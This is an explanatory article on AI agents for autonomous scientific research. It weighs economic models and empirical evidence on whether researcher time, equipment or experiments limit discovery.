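# AI agents for autonomous scientific research, and whether researcher time limits discovery

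## What AI research agents are and what a binding constraint means

An AI research agent is a language model that receives a research goal and a set of tools, then plans and acts over many steps to reach it. The tools usually include a search engine for scientific papers and a computer for running code, and sometimes robotic laboratory equipment. Developers have built such agents for chemistry, biology, mathematics, materials science and machine learning itself, and the most ambitious ones cover a whole project from hypothesis to finished paper. It is still unclear how much sound science these agents produce, and whether human researchers' time is the main limit on discovery. An agent that saves researchers' time speeds up science only to the extent that a shortage of that time was slowing it down.

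Researchers have been trying to automate science for about sixty years. In 1965 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum began work at Stanford on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings, using rules that chemists supplied. BACON, by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues, searched tables of numbers for equations and rediscovered known laws such as Kepler's third. Both programs worked on data that people gave them. Adam, a laboratory robot that Ross King's group reported in 2009, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments and revised its estimates. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. Adam worked in one narrow domain, as did its successor Eve,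 which screened drug compounds. Language models removed much of this limitation, because one general model could read papers, write code and draft text in almost any field. By August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI had combined these abilities in The AI Scientist, a system that went from idea to manuscript for about fifteen dollars a paper. *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes this history as a series of bottlenecks, in which researchers found a harder one each time machines took one over.

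### How an agent works

On its own, a language model responds to one text prompt with more text and stops, and it keeps no memory between calls. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies its instructions, describes the tools it may use, carries out its requests, stores its notes and controls when the run ends. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and calls the part that runs the loop a "harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense is more useful because any test of an agent measures the model and scaffold together, and a poor result may come from either.

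Suppose a biologist asks an agent whether a gene's activity predicts which patients respond to a drug. The model proposes a first step, such as a search for public patient data, and writes the request in a fixed format. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model then picks a dataset and writes a script to compare responders with non-responders, which the scaffold runs. The script may crash, or the difference between the groups may disappear after correcting for age. The scaffold adds the error message or new result to the text, and the model revises the script or the hypothesis and tries again. This accumulated text serves as short-term memory during the run. For long-term memory, the scaffold saves notes outside the model and retrieves them in later sessions. Larger systems add sub-agents, each with its own model and instructions, so that one can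 propose explanations while another looks for faults in them.

Revising matters because errors accumulate over a long project. If an agent gets each of seven stages right nine times in ten, and nothing catches the mistakes, it gets all seven right less than half the time (0.9 to the seventh power is about 0.48). An agent that tests each step can do much better, provided the tests detect the errors. A crashed script is easy to detect, but a badly chosen comparison group is harder to notice because it still produces a plausible number.

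Agents also lack some of what a working scientist knows. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, points to tacit knowledge that few papers record, such as a feel for getting a cell line to grow. Scientists can pass on part of this knowledge as "skills", short instruction files that tell an agent how to do a task. *Autonomous Agents for Scientific Discovery* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2025) also found that language-model agents still operated mainly through computation and simulation, although some can control instruments.

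### Who does what in a research project

A project begins when someone chooses a question, forms a hypothesis (a specific answer that could turn out false), and designs an experiment or calculation to distinguish it from rival hypotheses. Execution means running the code or doing the bench work. Analysis turns the raw output into a finding, and validation establishes whether the finding is true, by proof, further experiment, trial or replication. The write-up lets others use the finding. Real projects move back and forth between these stages, and people often return to the design after an analysis fails.

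AI systems differ in how much of the research they do. An assistant helps with single tasks. A directed agent carries out a project whose question a person has chosen. A fully autonomous system would also choose the question.

| Stage | Assistant | Directed agent | Fully autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Person | Person | System |
| Hypothesis | Person, perhaps with suggestions | Person or agent | System |
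| Design | Person | Agent, within limits a person sets | System |
| Execution | Person; the AI does single tasks, such as a script | Agent for computation; people or robots at the bench | System, with robots for physical work |
| Analysis | Person, with AI help | Agent; a person inspects it | System |
| Validation | Person | Agent runs checks; a person decides what to accept | System arranges its own tests |
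| Write-up | Person, with AI help | Agent drafts; a person answers for it | System |

Published scales have more steps and number them differently, so "level 4" is ambiguous unless the scale is named. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, Level 4 is the top of the scale and describes a directed agent. The researcher provides a question, a plan and a list of what has already failed, and the agent runs the experiments and keeps a report up to date. The researcher reads the report now and then and redirects the work. King's Level 4 requires more, because the system must formulate its own subsidiary questions within a domain that people define. King reserves Level 5 for systems that identify important problems themselves. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open mathematics and search model, also distinguishes its top level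 by who forms the objective.

Two further distinctions cut across the scale, namely who sets a project's direction and who accepts its result. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) emphasises the first, since people supply the direction and initial hypothesis and its Level 2 assistant executes set stages. At L2 in *AutoResearch AI* (2026), which focuses on how a project ends, an AI may run a long chain of steps, but people keep the authority to verify and accept the result. An agent can therefore do nearly all the labour in a project while people still set its direction and decide whether to accept the result.

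Most present systems fit that description. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working systems, most of them for machine-learning research, and found that 21 had at least one point where a human enters the process. King observes that people still choose the domain, the instruments and the permitted actions, and that systems rarely decide for themselves which problems are important. The boundary between human and AI work is moving fastest inside AI companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Anthropic rated its model Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, while people still set the higher-level direction. A single autonomy label for a whole system can mislead. The ZGCM-1 contributors rated their own AI tools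 task by task, at levels from L2 to L4, with more independence in operational work than in design. When a second reader in Ding and colleagues' survey re-labelled ten systems from their abstracts, the two readers agreed on the autonomy level for only half of them.

A system can reach the last row of the table without producing usable scientific work, meaning a result that other researchers can check and build on. Its manuscript may rest on a weak comparison, an invented citation, or one lucky result out of many attempts. The materials for checking are often missing. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 20 came with public code, but only nine came with the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run, and only nine came with any method for checking that a result was new. These counts measure disclosure, so a system with no public logs may still have produced true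 results, but outsiders would have a harder time verifying them.

Validation is also weak inside the loop. Nine of the systems fed results back into the next step, but only one, a materials-science platform that predates language-model agents, used an outside measurement to decide what that step would be. The others mostly relied on an internal score. An agent that improves its score makes scientific progress only if a higher score means its findings are closer to the truth.

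### What a binding constraint is

The term "binding constraint" comes from economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked why the same reforms worked in some poor countries and did nothing in others. They argued that an economy faces many obstacles at once, and that removing one helps only if it is among those holding growth back. They assign each obstacle a number, λ, which measures the direct gain from easing it slightly. A constraint that does not bind has a λ of zero. The size of an obstacle is a poor guide to its importance. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, for example, and gain almost nothing by lifting the tax, because its firms have few projects worth borrowing for.

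An input is the binding constraint on research if adding a little more of it would raise output, while adding more of the other inputs without it would not. The test is to increase one input, hold the rest fixed, and see whether output rises.

Take a laboratory whose people design 10 experiments a month. The bench can run 4, and 1 design in 10 succeeds. With p for the success rate, D for designs and B for bench runs,

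successes per month = p × min(D, B) = 0.1 × 4 = 0.4,

or about one success every ten weeks or so. Now give the laboratory an agent that doubles the designs to 20. The bench still runs 4, so output stays at 0.4 and the pile of untested designs grows from 6 a month to 16. Doubling the bench to 8 runs, with no agent at all, doubles the successes to 0.8. The λ of a design is zero and the λ of a bench run is 0.1, until the bench reaches 10 runs a month. Past that point designs become the binding constraint and the agent starts to pay.

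The calculation assumes that the laboratory picks its 4 experiments at random. If someone could tell perfectly which designs would work, the laboratory would run those first. Ten designs contain one good one on average, so output would rise from 0.4 to about 1 success a month with no new designs or equipment. Twenty designs would then yield almost 2. With bench capacity fixed, extra designs raise output only if the laboratory can choose among them. An agent could help by choosing better, which would raise the success rate rather than the number of designs.

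Extra designs can even do harm. Hausmann and colleagues warn that easing one constraint may worsen another. Suppose the people who run the laboratory's bench must also read every design, and reading ten more designs takes them as long as one run. The bench now completes 3 runs, and expected successes fall to 0.3.

The reason the bench stops at 4 also matters. If each run needs a trained person to attend to it for a week, researcher time is the binding constraint, and a robot or a technician would relieve it. If each run fills a tray of cells that take a month to grow, and the incubator holds four trays, the limits are calendar time and equipment, and freeing up people's time will not change them. In its essay, Google DeepMind argues that the second situation is common. It says that agents have made ideas easy to produce, while scientists already struggle to get time in experimental facilities,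 and that even an automated laboratory has to wait for a reaction to finish. The company has an interest in this diagnosis because it sells AI and is investing in automated laboratories, but nobody disputes that cells take time to grow.

Real inputs are rarely as rigid as the formula's minimum implies, and economic models let one partly replace another, but the logic of the test still holds. Santos and Hani argue in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that whether skilled people are the constraint must always be judged relative to the other inputs that put their skills to use. By 2005, Ghana had raised its average schooling close to Mexico's level while its income per head stagnated. Thailand added less schooling, but its income grew rapidly.

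### Three versions of the claim about researcher time

"Researcher time limits discovery" can mean several things, and an agent would help with some of them much more than with others.

The claim that researcher time limits discovery may mean that researchers have too few hours to carry out their work. They know what to do and could judge the result, but reading, coding, data cleaning and bench work fill the week. A directed agent is the natural remedy. If this version of the claim is right, usable output should rise soon after agents take over execution, even though people still choose every question and check every answer. The gain depends on the share of a project's time spent on execution. If that share is 80%, an agent that did the work instantly could make the project at most five times as fast; if it is 30%, at most about 1.4 times. Pistillo and colleagues apply the same reasoning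 to AI companies, where automating each stage leaves the remaining human steps as the slowest part.

On another reading, the shortage is of expert judgement and attention, which are needed to decide which of 20 designs to test in the lab, notice an unfair comparison, or follow a long proof to the end. Making execution easier then leaves more work waiting for the same few experts. Vivek Natarajan, who co-leads work on one of Google DeepMind's research agents, says that a single invented claim deep in a document can invalidate all of it, and that finding the claim can take a specialist. Thang Luong, who leads one of the company's mathematics projects, expects "proof indigestion", with results arriving faster than people can review them. If this reading is right, candidate results should rise sharply while confirmed ones rise little, except where a machine can do the checking. Agents would relieve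 the shortage only to the extent that their own judgement proved reliable. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, expect people to remain central to framing problems and to critical judgement, in effect forecasting that this shortage will last.

Discovery may instead be limited by the number of researchers. Each brings different training and different hunches about what is worth trying, so a field with twice as many may explore twice as many directions, which longer hours for the existing staff would not achieve. If so, discovery should respond more to changes in the number of scientists, through migration, war or funding, than to help with chores. Santos and Hani distinguish a shortage of skills from skills in the wrong place. A country whose biologists spend their days on grant applications has the second problem, which a directed agent can ease, while a country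 with hardly any biologists has the first and needs something closer to a fully autonomous system. Even then, a thousand agents built on one model could add far fewer new directions than a thousand researchers would. Ding and colleagues cite work in which the pool of ideas became less varied when many users drew on the same models, a loss that scoring each idea separately cannot reveal.

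## Economic models of researchers, ideas and bottlenecks

Economists who study long-run growth pay special attention to AI in research because they treat new ideas as something a society produces, with researchers as the main input. In *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones grants that AI may transform the production of ordinary goods, but argues that it would matter more if AI changed the rate of growth itself through research. Researchers' time looks very scarce in models where they are the only input, but in models with several inputs, even an unlimited supply of one can achieve little.

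### The idea production function

Most of this work starts from an equation called the idea production function:

Ȧ = α × S^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, which economists usually infer from the economy's productivity, and Ȧ ("A dot") is the amount of new knowledge per year. S is the number of researchers, and α is a constant for how efficient they are. The exponent λ measures crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles what they find, and if it is below 1, they find less than double because some of them duplicate each other's work. (This λ is unrelated to the one that Hausmann and colleagues use for the value of easing a constraint.) The exponent φ measures how past ideas affect new ones. It is positive if existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier, as better microscopes do in biology, and negative if earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

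Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

Ȧ/A = α × S^λ / A^(1−φ)

In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, λ and φ both equal 1. The denominator drops out and the growth rate is αS, so a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing at a constant percentage rate forever. If φ is below 1, the denominator rises as knowledge accumulates, so the number of researchers has to keep rising to hold the growth rate steady.

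### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested Romer's model industry by industry. They divided the growth rate of some measure of progress by the number of researchers working on it to get research productivity, which should stay constant if the model is right.

Research productivity for computer chips fell by a factor of 18 from 1971 to 2014, or 6.8% a year. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years throughout that period, or roughly 35% growth a year, but the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. The size of the fall depends on whose spending counts as chip research. It is a factor of 8 on the narrowest industry-wide measure and 26 on the broadest. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

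Crop yields grew by about 1.5% a year on average, while research on them expanded much faster. The figures below cover the United States from 1969 to 2009. The narrow measure of research counts only research on better seeds, and the broad one adds research on protecting crops, such as pesticides.

| Crop | Rise in research effort (narrow) | Yearly change in productivity (narrow) | Rise in research effort (broad) | Yearly change in productivity (broad) |
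|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23.0-fold | −9.9% | 5.3-fold | −6.2% |
| Soybeans | 23.4-fold | −7.3% | 7.3-fold | −4.4% |
| Cotton | 10.6-fold | −3.4% | 1.7-fold | +1.3% |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | −6.1% | 2.0-fold | −3.3% |

The only exception is cotton on the broad measure. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

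These results depend on how one counts ideas. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a percentage improvement, so steady growth of 35% a year means a steady flow of ideas. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, point out that an idea could equally be counted as adding a fixed number of transistors. Chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, so on that definition research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. They also object that the medical case studies count years of life gained, which is a fixed amount rather than a percentage. Bloom and colleagues concede part of this in their paper, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection weakens any claim about how hard ideas are to find, but the chip industry still needed 18 times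 the effort to keep the same doubling time.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, represent these findings in the equation by setting λ to 1 and φ to −2, which makes the growth rate αS/A³. Each time knowledge doubles, keeping the growth rate constant requires eight times as many researchers.

### The burden of knowledge

In a 2009 paper, which Bloom and colleagues summarise, Benjamin Jones showed that inventors were first patenting at older ages and that research teams had grown. He proposed that a burden of knowledge explains both, which is one reason why research effort might have to rise. As a field accumulates results, newcomers need more years of study before they can do anything new, and each knows a narrower part of the field, so they need more colleagues. Someone who starts independent research at 25 and stops at 65 has 40 productive years. If training lasts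 until 30, that falls to 35, so the same number of researchers has an eighth less research time.

Both lines of work suggest that researcher effort is scarce. If steady progress takes more and more researchers, and each takes longer to train, progress will slow once a country can no longer expand its research workforce. An agent that has already learned the literature and can do a trained researcher's work would then be very valuable.

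Neither the idea production function nor the data from Bloom and colleagues shows that researchers are the only limit. The function has one input, so it cannot show whether another input is scarcer. Bloom and colleagues calculate the "effective number of researchers" by dividing total research spending, including equipment and materials, by the average earnings of college-educated men. A chip company that buys a costly machine therefore adds "researchers" without hiring anyone. There are good theoretical reasons for measuring effort this way, but the 18-fold rise could consist of people, machines or both.

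The cancer figures show how much the choice of input matters. Bloom and colleagues use publications of clinical trials as one measure of research effort. Each publication was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. The decline resembles the one in chips, but because effort is counted in trials, it could as easily suggest a shortage of trials as of researchers. Benjamin Jones's evidence has a similar gap. Ages at first patent and team sizes show that research requires more training and more people, but not what limits a team once it is fully trained.

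Even if researchers were the only input, a low φ would limit what agents could add. Suppose agents multiply the effective number of researchers by ten, once, with λ at 1 and φ at −2. The stock of knowledge, A, at first grows ten times as fast, but the larger stock makes further ideas harder to find, and growth gradually returns to its old rate. In the long run, A is about 2.2 times as large as it would otherwise have been (the cube root of ten). Growth would stay faster only if the supply of agents kept growing faster than the supply of researchers did before.

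### Two inputs and a ceiling

Now let discovery need two things, researcher effort L and experiments E. Economists often combine inputs like these in a constant-elasticity function:

Y = [½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is the number of findings per year, and the two halves give the inputs equal weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. L and E are multiples of their present levels, so L, E and Y all start at 1.

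If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

Y = 2 / (1/L + 1/E).

If E stays at 1 and agents raise L to 10, Y is 2/(0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. As L grows without limit, 1/L approaches zero and Y approaches 2, so an unlimited supply of researcher effort, human or artificial, at most doubles the output of findings.

If σ is 2, the formula becomes Y = (½√L + ½√E)². Y then rises with L without limit, and there are some findings even without experiments. That may suit a branch of mathematics, where more reasoning can replace a calculation, but it poorly describes testing whether a drug is safe. If σ is 1, the formula is Y = √(L × E), which also has no ceiling but is zero without experiments.

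| Elasticity σ | L doubles | L rises tenfold | L rises a hundredfold | L without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30 | no ceiling |

The first column of results varies little with the elasticity. A laboratory that doubled its research staff would see output rise by 25% to 46%, and noisy data could easily hide differences within that range. The rows differ clearly only when L becomes very large, which no laboratory had experienced before agents, so past records are a weak guide to the elasticity, the number that matters most.

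The inputs need not have equal weights. Jones and Tonetti derive the general ceiling for σ below 1. If s is the share of total cost that goes to the work AI takes over, unlimited automation of that work multiplies output by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

With s at one half and σ at 0.5, this gives 2 again. Economists who pick an elasticity of exactly one therefore remove the ceiling by assumption. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) assumes an elasticity of one, but in its model competition between research firms creates a different obstacle. AI helps each firm combine ideas from distant fields, but it also helps the firm's rivals, who then displace each innovation sooner. Under some conditions, once AI does more than a certain share of the research tasks, firms turn from radical projects to incremental ones.

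The same arithmetic applies to the duration of a single project. Suppose a project takes ten months, six for researcher work and four for waiting on experiments. If agents do the researcher work ten times faster, that work takes 0.6 months and the whole project takes 4.6, making it 10/4.6, or about 2.2, times faster. Even if the agents worked instantly, the project would still take four months, so the maximum speedup is 10/4 = 2.5. This is the elasticity-0.5 formula with weights of 60% and 40%, because the durations of sequential stages add up.

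The ceiling of 2.5 applies to the speed of one project. A researcher who used to spend six months on one project can now direct ten in that time. If the laboratory can run ten sets of experiments at once, ten times as many projects finish, although each still takes at least four months. If it can run only one set at a time, the projects have to queue. Slow experiments delay each answer, but a shortage of experimental capacity limits the number of answers, and only more capacity would relieve that shortage.

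### Weak links in the whole economy

Economists say a production process has weak links when it has many steps and an elasticity below one, so that its scarcest step limits its total output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in a 2019 chapter. They divided the production of goods and ideas into tasks and let machines take over a growing fraction of them. In their model, bottlenecks could hold back growth even with a great deal of automation, but growth could become explosive if AI took over every task in both goods and research. Charles Jones and Tonetti build on this chapter.

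Software accounts for about 2% of US output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, output would rise by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. If it instead did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, output would rise by 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than a fifth at 0.3, the value they prefer.

Their full model adds feedback. Automation raises output, part of which funds more research, and the resulting ideas improve machines and allow further automation. If machines throughout the economy improve at the pace of American business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend (19% in an earlier draft). If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always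 perform some essential tasks.

The paper's historical evidence supports its central mechanism better than its dates. Even with their most cautious elasticity, Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 57% of US business productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if no more tasks had been automated. But they measured how many tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". Halving the automation rate obtained from ChatGPT cuts the estimated gap between how fast machines and people improve from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

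### Human judgement as the scarce input

Weak-link models neither support nor contradict the view that researcher time limits discovery, because the formula caps output at whichever input is scarce. In the example with L and E, experiments are scarce and researchers plentiful. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the scarce input is human labour on the tasks that machines cannot yet do.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, treats human judgement as a weak link in research. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting and which hypothesis to test. On this view, agents make research cheap to carry out, and the remaining hours of expert judgement become more valuable. Jones expects large gains only after the vast majority of weak links have gone. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade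 or two at least* (2026), a commentary on the published article, stresses that Jones accepts very rapid progress in AI itself, and that his forecast is modest entirely because of the tasks around it.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe AI as a tool for search. A chemist who wants a molecule that binds to a certain protein faces far more candidates than anyone could test, and a model trained on past results can rank them so that the laboratory tries the likeliest first. The economists split research into four stages (generating questions, ideas and designs, then testing), each with its own productivity, and multiply the four together:

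ω = α × β × γ × δ

Here α stands for questions, β for ideas, γ for designs and δ for tests, and ω is the productivity of science as a whole. New knowledge per year is then ω × A × S. Current AI tools help some stages more than others. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts protein shapes, has helped greatly with design, while tools for finding good questions have had subtler effects. Biology is also rich in data and gives AI tools more to search than physics, where unexplained observations are rare.

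Better ranking therefore helps even a laboratory that is already running as many experiments as it can, like the earlier one with 4 runs a month. But a model learns to rank from past experiments, so the gain should be smallest where there is little data.

Agrawal and colleagues keep people in the process because they expect judgement to remain hard for AI. By judgement they mean seeing what matters in a situation, weighing conflicting aims and guessing at causes when there is little data. This is a working assumption over a horizon of about ten years, which the model does not test. They also follow Romer in setting φ at 1, so doubling ω permanently doubles the growth rate. With φ at −2, the same doubling would leave the stock of knowledge only about 26% larger in the long run.

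Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a single laboratory in which the leader's judgement is fixed and execution can expand. Output is C^(1−β) × X^β, where C is the leader's judgement, X is the amount of execution, and β is the weight on execution. The model sets the share of execution tasks that only a person can do. In the benchmark, β is 0.6 and AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs. If AI can do every execution task, the laboratory's output grows to about 32 times the original. If 30% of the tasks must stay with people, it grows to only about 4.4 times the original. Fixed judgement never caps output, because the elasticity of substitution between judgement and execution is one, but the leader's attention is spread over ever more projects. The model also assumes that the laboratory can buy any amount of execution at a constant price, which rules out a queue for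 equipment.

### How faster automation could escape the ceiling

All the ceilings above assume that the set of automated tasks stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of all work allows at most a doubling, while automating 90% allows a tenfold rise and 99% a hundredfold rise, so most of the gain comes from the last few tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the difference between the two groups' forecasts to how seriously each takes such bottlenecks.

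Jones and Tonetti work out what happens as the set grows. If 5% of tasks can never be automated, output rises a great deal (20-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, about 3.6-fold at 0.3), after which growth sinks to the rate at which people improve at those remaining tasks. If machines take over every task within a finite time, growth explodes. In between lies the case where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The outcome then depends on a number they call Φ, which is approximately

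Φ ≈ (h + x/(1−σ)) / g.

In this formula, h is the yearly rate at which people get better at their tasks, x is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks, and g is the economy's initial growth rate. If Φ is above 1, each round of automation speeds up the next enough to make growth explode, while below 1 growth rises and then settles. Jones and Tonetti use 0.5% for h, 3% for g and 0.3 for σ. In American business, the human share of tasks shrank by about 1.7% a year, which puts Φ close to 1. At the computer industry's rate of 4% a year, Φ is about 2.

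The historical pace of automation thus lies almost exactly at the threshold, so a modest error in measuring it would change the long-run forecast. The timing of the explosion is less sensitive. Even with Φ at 2, the simulated explosion takes about 40 years, because the weak links hold growth back until automation has removed nearly all of them. In a 2026 model of linked fields of innovation by Davidson and colleagues, which Bazzichi and colleagues summarise, growth can explode even while bottlenecks remain, provided that automation advances fast enough.

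To escape the ceiling, a laboratory must extend automation to E as well as L. Robots could run more experiments, simulations could replace some of them, or people freed from desk work by agents could move to the bench. The elasticity may also rise with time, because a laboratory that adopts an agent has the same instruments at first, but over ten years it can choose methods that use more computation and fewer bench runs. Jones and Tonetti argue similarly that, in the economy, the elasticity between capital and labour is no longer the σ that links tasks once firms can change which tasks they give to machines.

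Their σ of 0.3 is for the production of goods, as is the estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour that they cite from the economist Alwyn Young. Substitution could be easier or harder in research, and probably differs between mathematics and clinical cancer research. The few attempts to estimate the elasticity within research use data from AI companies, where experiments are run on computers.

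## Evidence on what science gains from people, time, money and equipment

Growth models show what happens if one input to research is scarce, but only measurement can establish which input is scarce. Bloom and colleagues counted people and equipment together, but other economists have tried to separate them. Some study sudden losses, such as a fire that destroys a laboratory but leaves its staff unharmed. Others ask researchers how much salary they would give up for more funding or less administration.

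### Losing scientists and losing buildings

Successful departments attract both good scientists and good facilities, so a simple correlation cannot show which of the two makes them successful. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, from German universities, and during the Second World War Allied bombing destroyed university facilities. To get around the correlation problem, Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these two events to compare how losing people and losing buildings affected science departments.

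The first shock is the percentage of a department's scientists who were dismissed, and the second is the percentage of its facilities that bombs destroyed. Waldinger measures the effect on research output in standard deviations, which show how widely output typically varies. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its facilities lowered it by 0.05. If output followed a bell curve, the first loss would move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the second to about the 48th.

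The fall in output after the dismissals persisted in the long run, while the bombed departments recovered. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage than other dismissals, because stars are key to attracting other successful scientists.

This is good evidence that people mattered more than buildings to the science of that period, but it doesn't show that researcher time was the binding constraint. Ten per cent of a department's scientists need not cost the same as 10% of its buildings. If the scientists cost four times as much, the two losses did equal damage per mark spent. The effects of a loss also last longer when it is harder to replace what was lost. A department could rebuild a lecture hall in a few years, but it could not simply hire another leading physicist.

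The effect of losing a research input is also an imperfect guide to the effect of gaining more of it. Suppose a laboratory designs 10 experiments a month and can run exactly 10. If it loses one design or one run, it completes 9. If it gains one more design or one more run, but not both, it still completes 10. Agents add to research capacity, so evidence about their effects needs to come from a sudden addition to research inputs, such as the release of AlphaFold's predicted protein structures.

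Finally, the dismissals removed scientists along with their ideas, training and ability to attract colleagues. Waldinger's result is therefore mainly evidence about whether discovery depends on the number of researchers, and it tells us little about what the same scientists would have done with ten more hours a week.

### Equipment that contains researchers' time

Scientists in many fields now depend on equipment that building work could not replace. Particle physicists found the Higgs boson with the Large Hadron Collider, and a department that lost access to it could not make up for that by renovating. Much smaller laboratories also have materials that cannot be bought. In January 2002, an accidental fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed equipment and materials in two laboratories that did cancer-related research. The university put the cost at four million dollars,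 but one of the scientists considered the worst loss to be genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) collected 102 such events from 1980 to 2012, including fires, natural disasters, technical failures and attacks by activists. They left out events that killed or injured scientists and those that seemed to result from a scientist's own carelessness. They paired each head of an affected laboratory with a scientist elsewhere who had a similar field, career stage, publication record and institution, for a total of 488 people. They estimated the effect of the loss by comparing the two groups after the event.

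Publications by the affected scientists fell by 16% on average, or 18% when weighted by impact, and showed no sign of recovery 20 years later. Several patterns suggest that the lost equipment was responsible. The fall was larger where the damage exceeded $100,000, and publications barely changed for colleagues in the same department whose laboratories were undamaged. The fall was also concentrated in papers that listed the laboratory head last, the usual position for the person who provided the laboratory.

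What the scientists lost explains most of the apparent conflict with Waldinger's finding. Those who lost only generic equipment, the kind that vendors sell, had at most a two-year dip in output. The lasting fall came from the loss of specialised equipment and materials that scientists had made themselves. Waldinger also follows departments rather than individual scientists, and a department can recover by renovating or hiring even if a scientist whose specimens burned never recovers.

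In Baruffaldi and Gaessler's model, scientists divide their time between building specialised capital and producing results:

growth of K = i × G, and R = (1 − i) × A × K^β.

R is research output, A is how productive the topic is, K is the stock of specialised capital, and β is how much that capital matters to output. G is generic equipment, and i is the share of time spent building specialised capital. In this model, a scientist does best to build first and publish later. After a fire, the scientist must go back to building, which reduces output immediately. The generic equipment has aged by then, so each hour of building adds less specialised capital than before, and the stock never reaches the level it would have reached without the fire.

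Some of what accountants record as equipment is therefore the product of researchers' time in earlier years. That makes it hard to say whether people or equipment limited the Santa Cruz laboratories. An AI agent might shorten the work of replacing a lost asset if it were analysis software, but would help much less if it were a genetic strain.

Scientists in older laboratories tended to change research direction after losing specialised equipment, and their output recovered. Those in the oldest laboratories who lost only off-the-shelf equipment became more productive than before, presumably because they replaced it with something newer. Baruffaldi and Gaessler caution that heads of older laboratories also tend to be more senior and better connected, which could explain part of the recovery. Their study includes no comparable loss of people, so unlike Waldinger's, it cannot show whether losing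 people or losing equipment does more harm.

A shortage of materials can also change what scientists study. *Fire and Mice* (Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler, 2020) examines a 1989 fire at the Jackson Laboratory, which ran the world's largest mouse-breeding facility. The fire killed about 400,000 mice and left biomedical researchers across North America short of them. Affected scientists moved towards topics that were new to them and drew less on their earlier work. Counting papers would not reveal this effect.

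### How professors spend their week

None of these shocks changed how many hours a scientist had. The best starting point for studying scientists' hours is the survey in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) emailed roughly 131,000 professors in all fields at about 150 of the most research-intensive universities in the United States, and received about 4,400 complete answers, a response rate of 3.3%. Respondents had publication and grant records close to those of non-respondents, although medical schools were under-represented. The busiest professors may still have been less likely to reply.

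Respondents estimated what their typical week would look like over the next five years. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) used 4,003 answers from the same survey, and the figures below come from those answers.

| Task | Average hours a week | Share of the average week | Median hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 18.5 | 38% | 17.4 |
| Fundraising | 4.5 | 9% | 2.7 |
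| Administration | 7.5 | 15% | 5.8 |
| Teaching and other work | 18.1 | 37% | 17.2 |
| Total | 48.6 | 100% | 48.0 |

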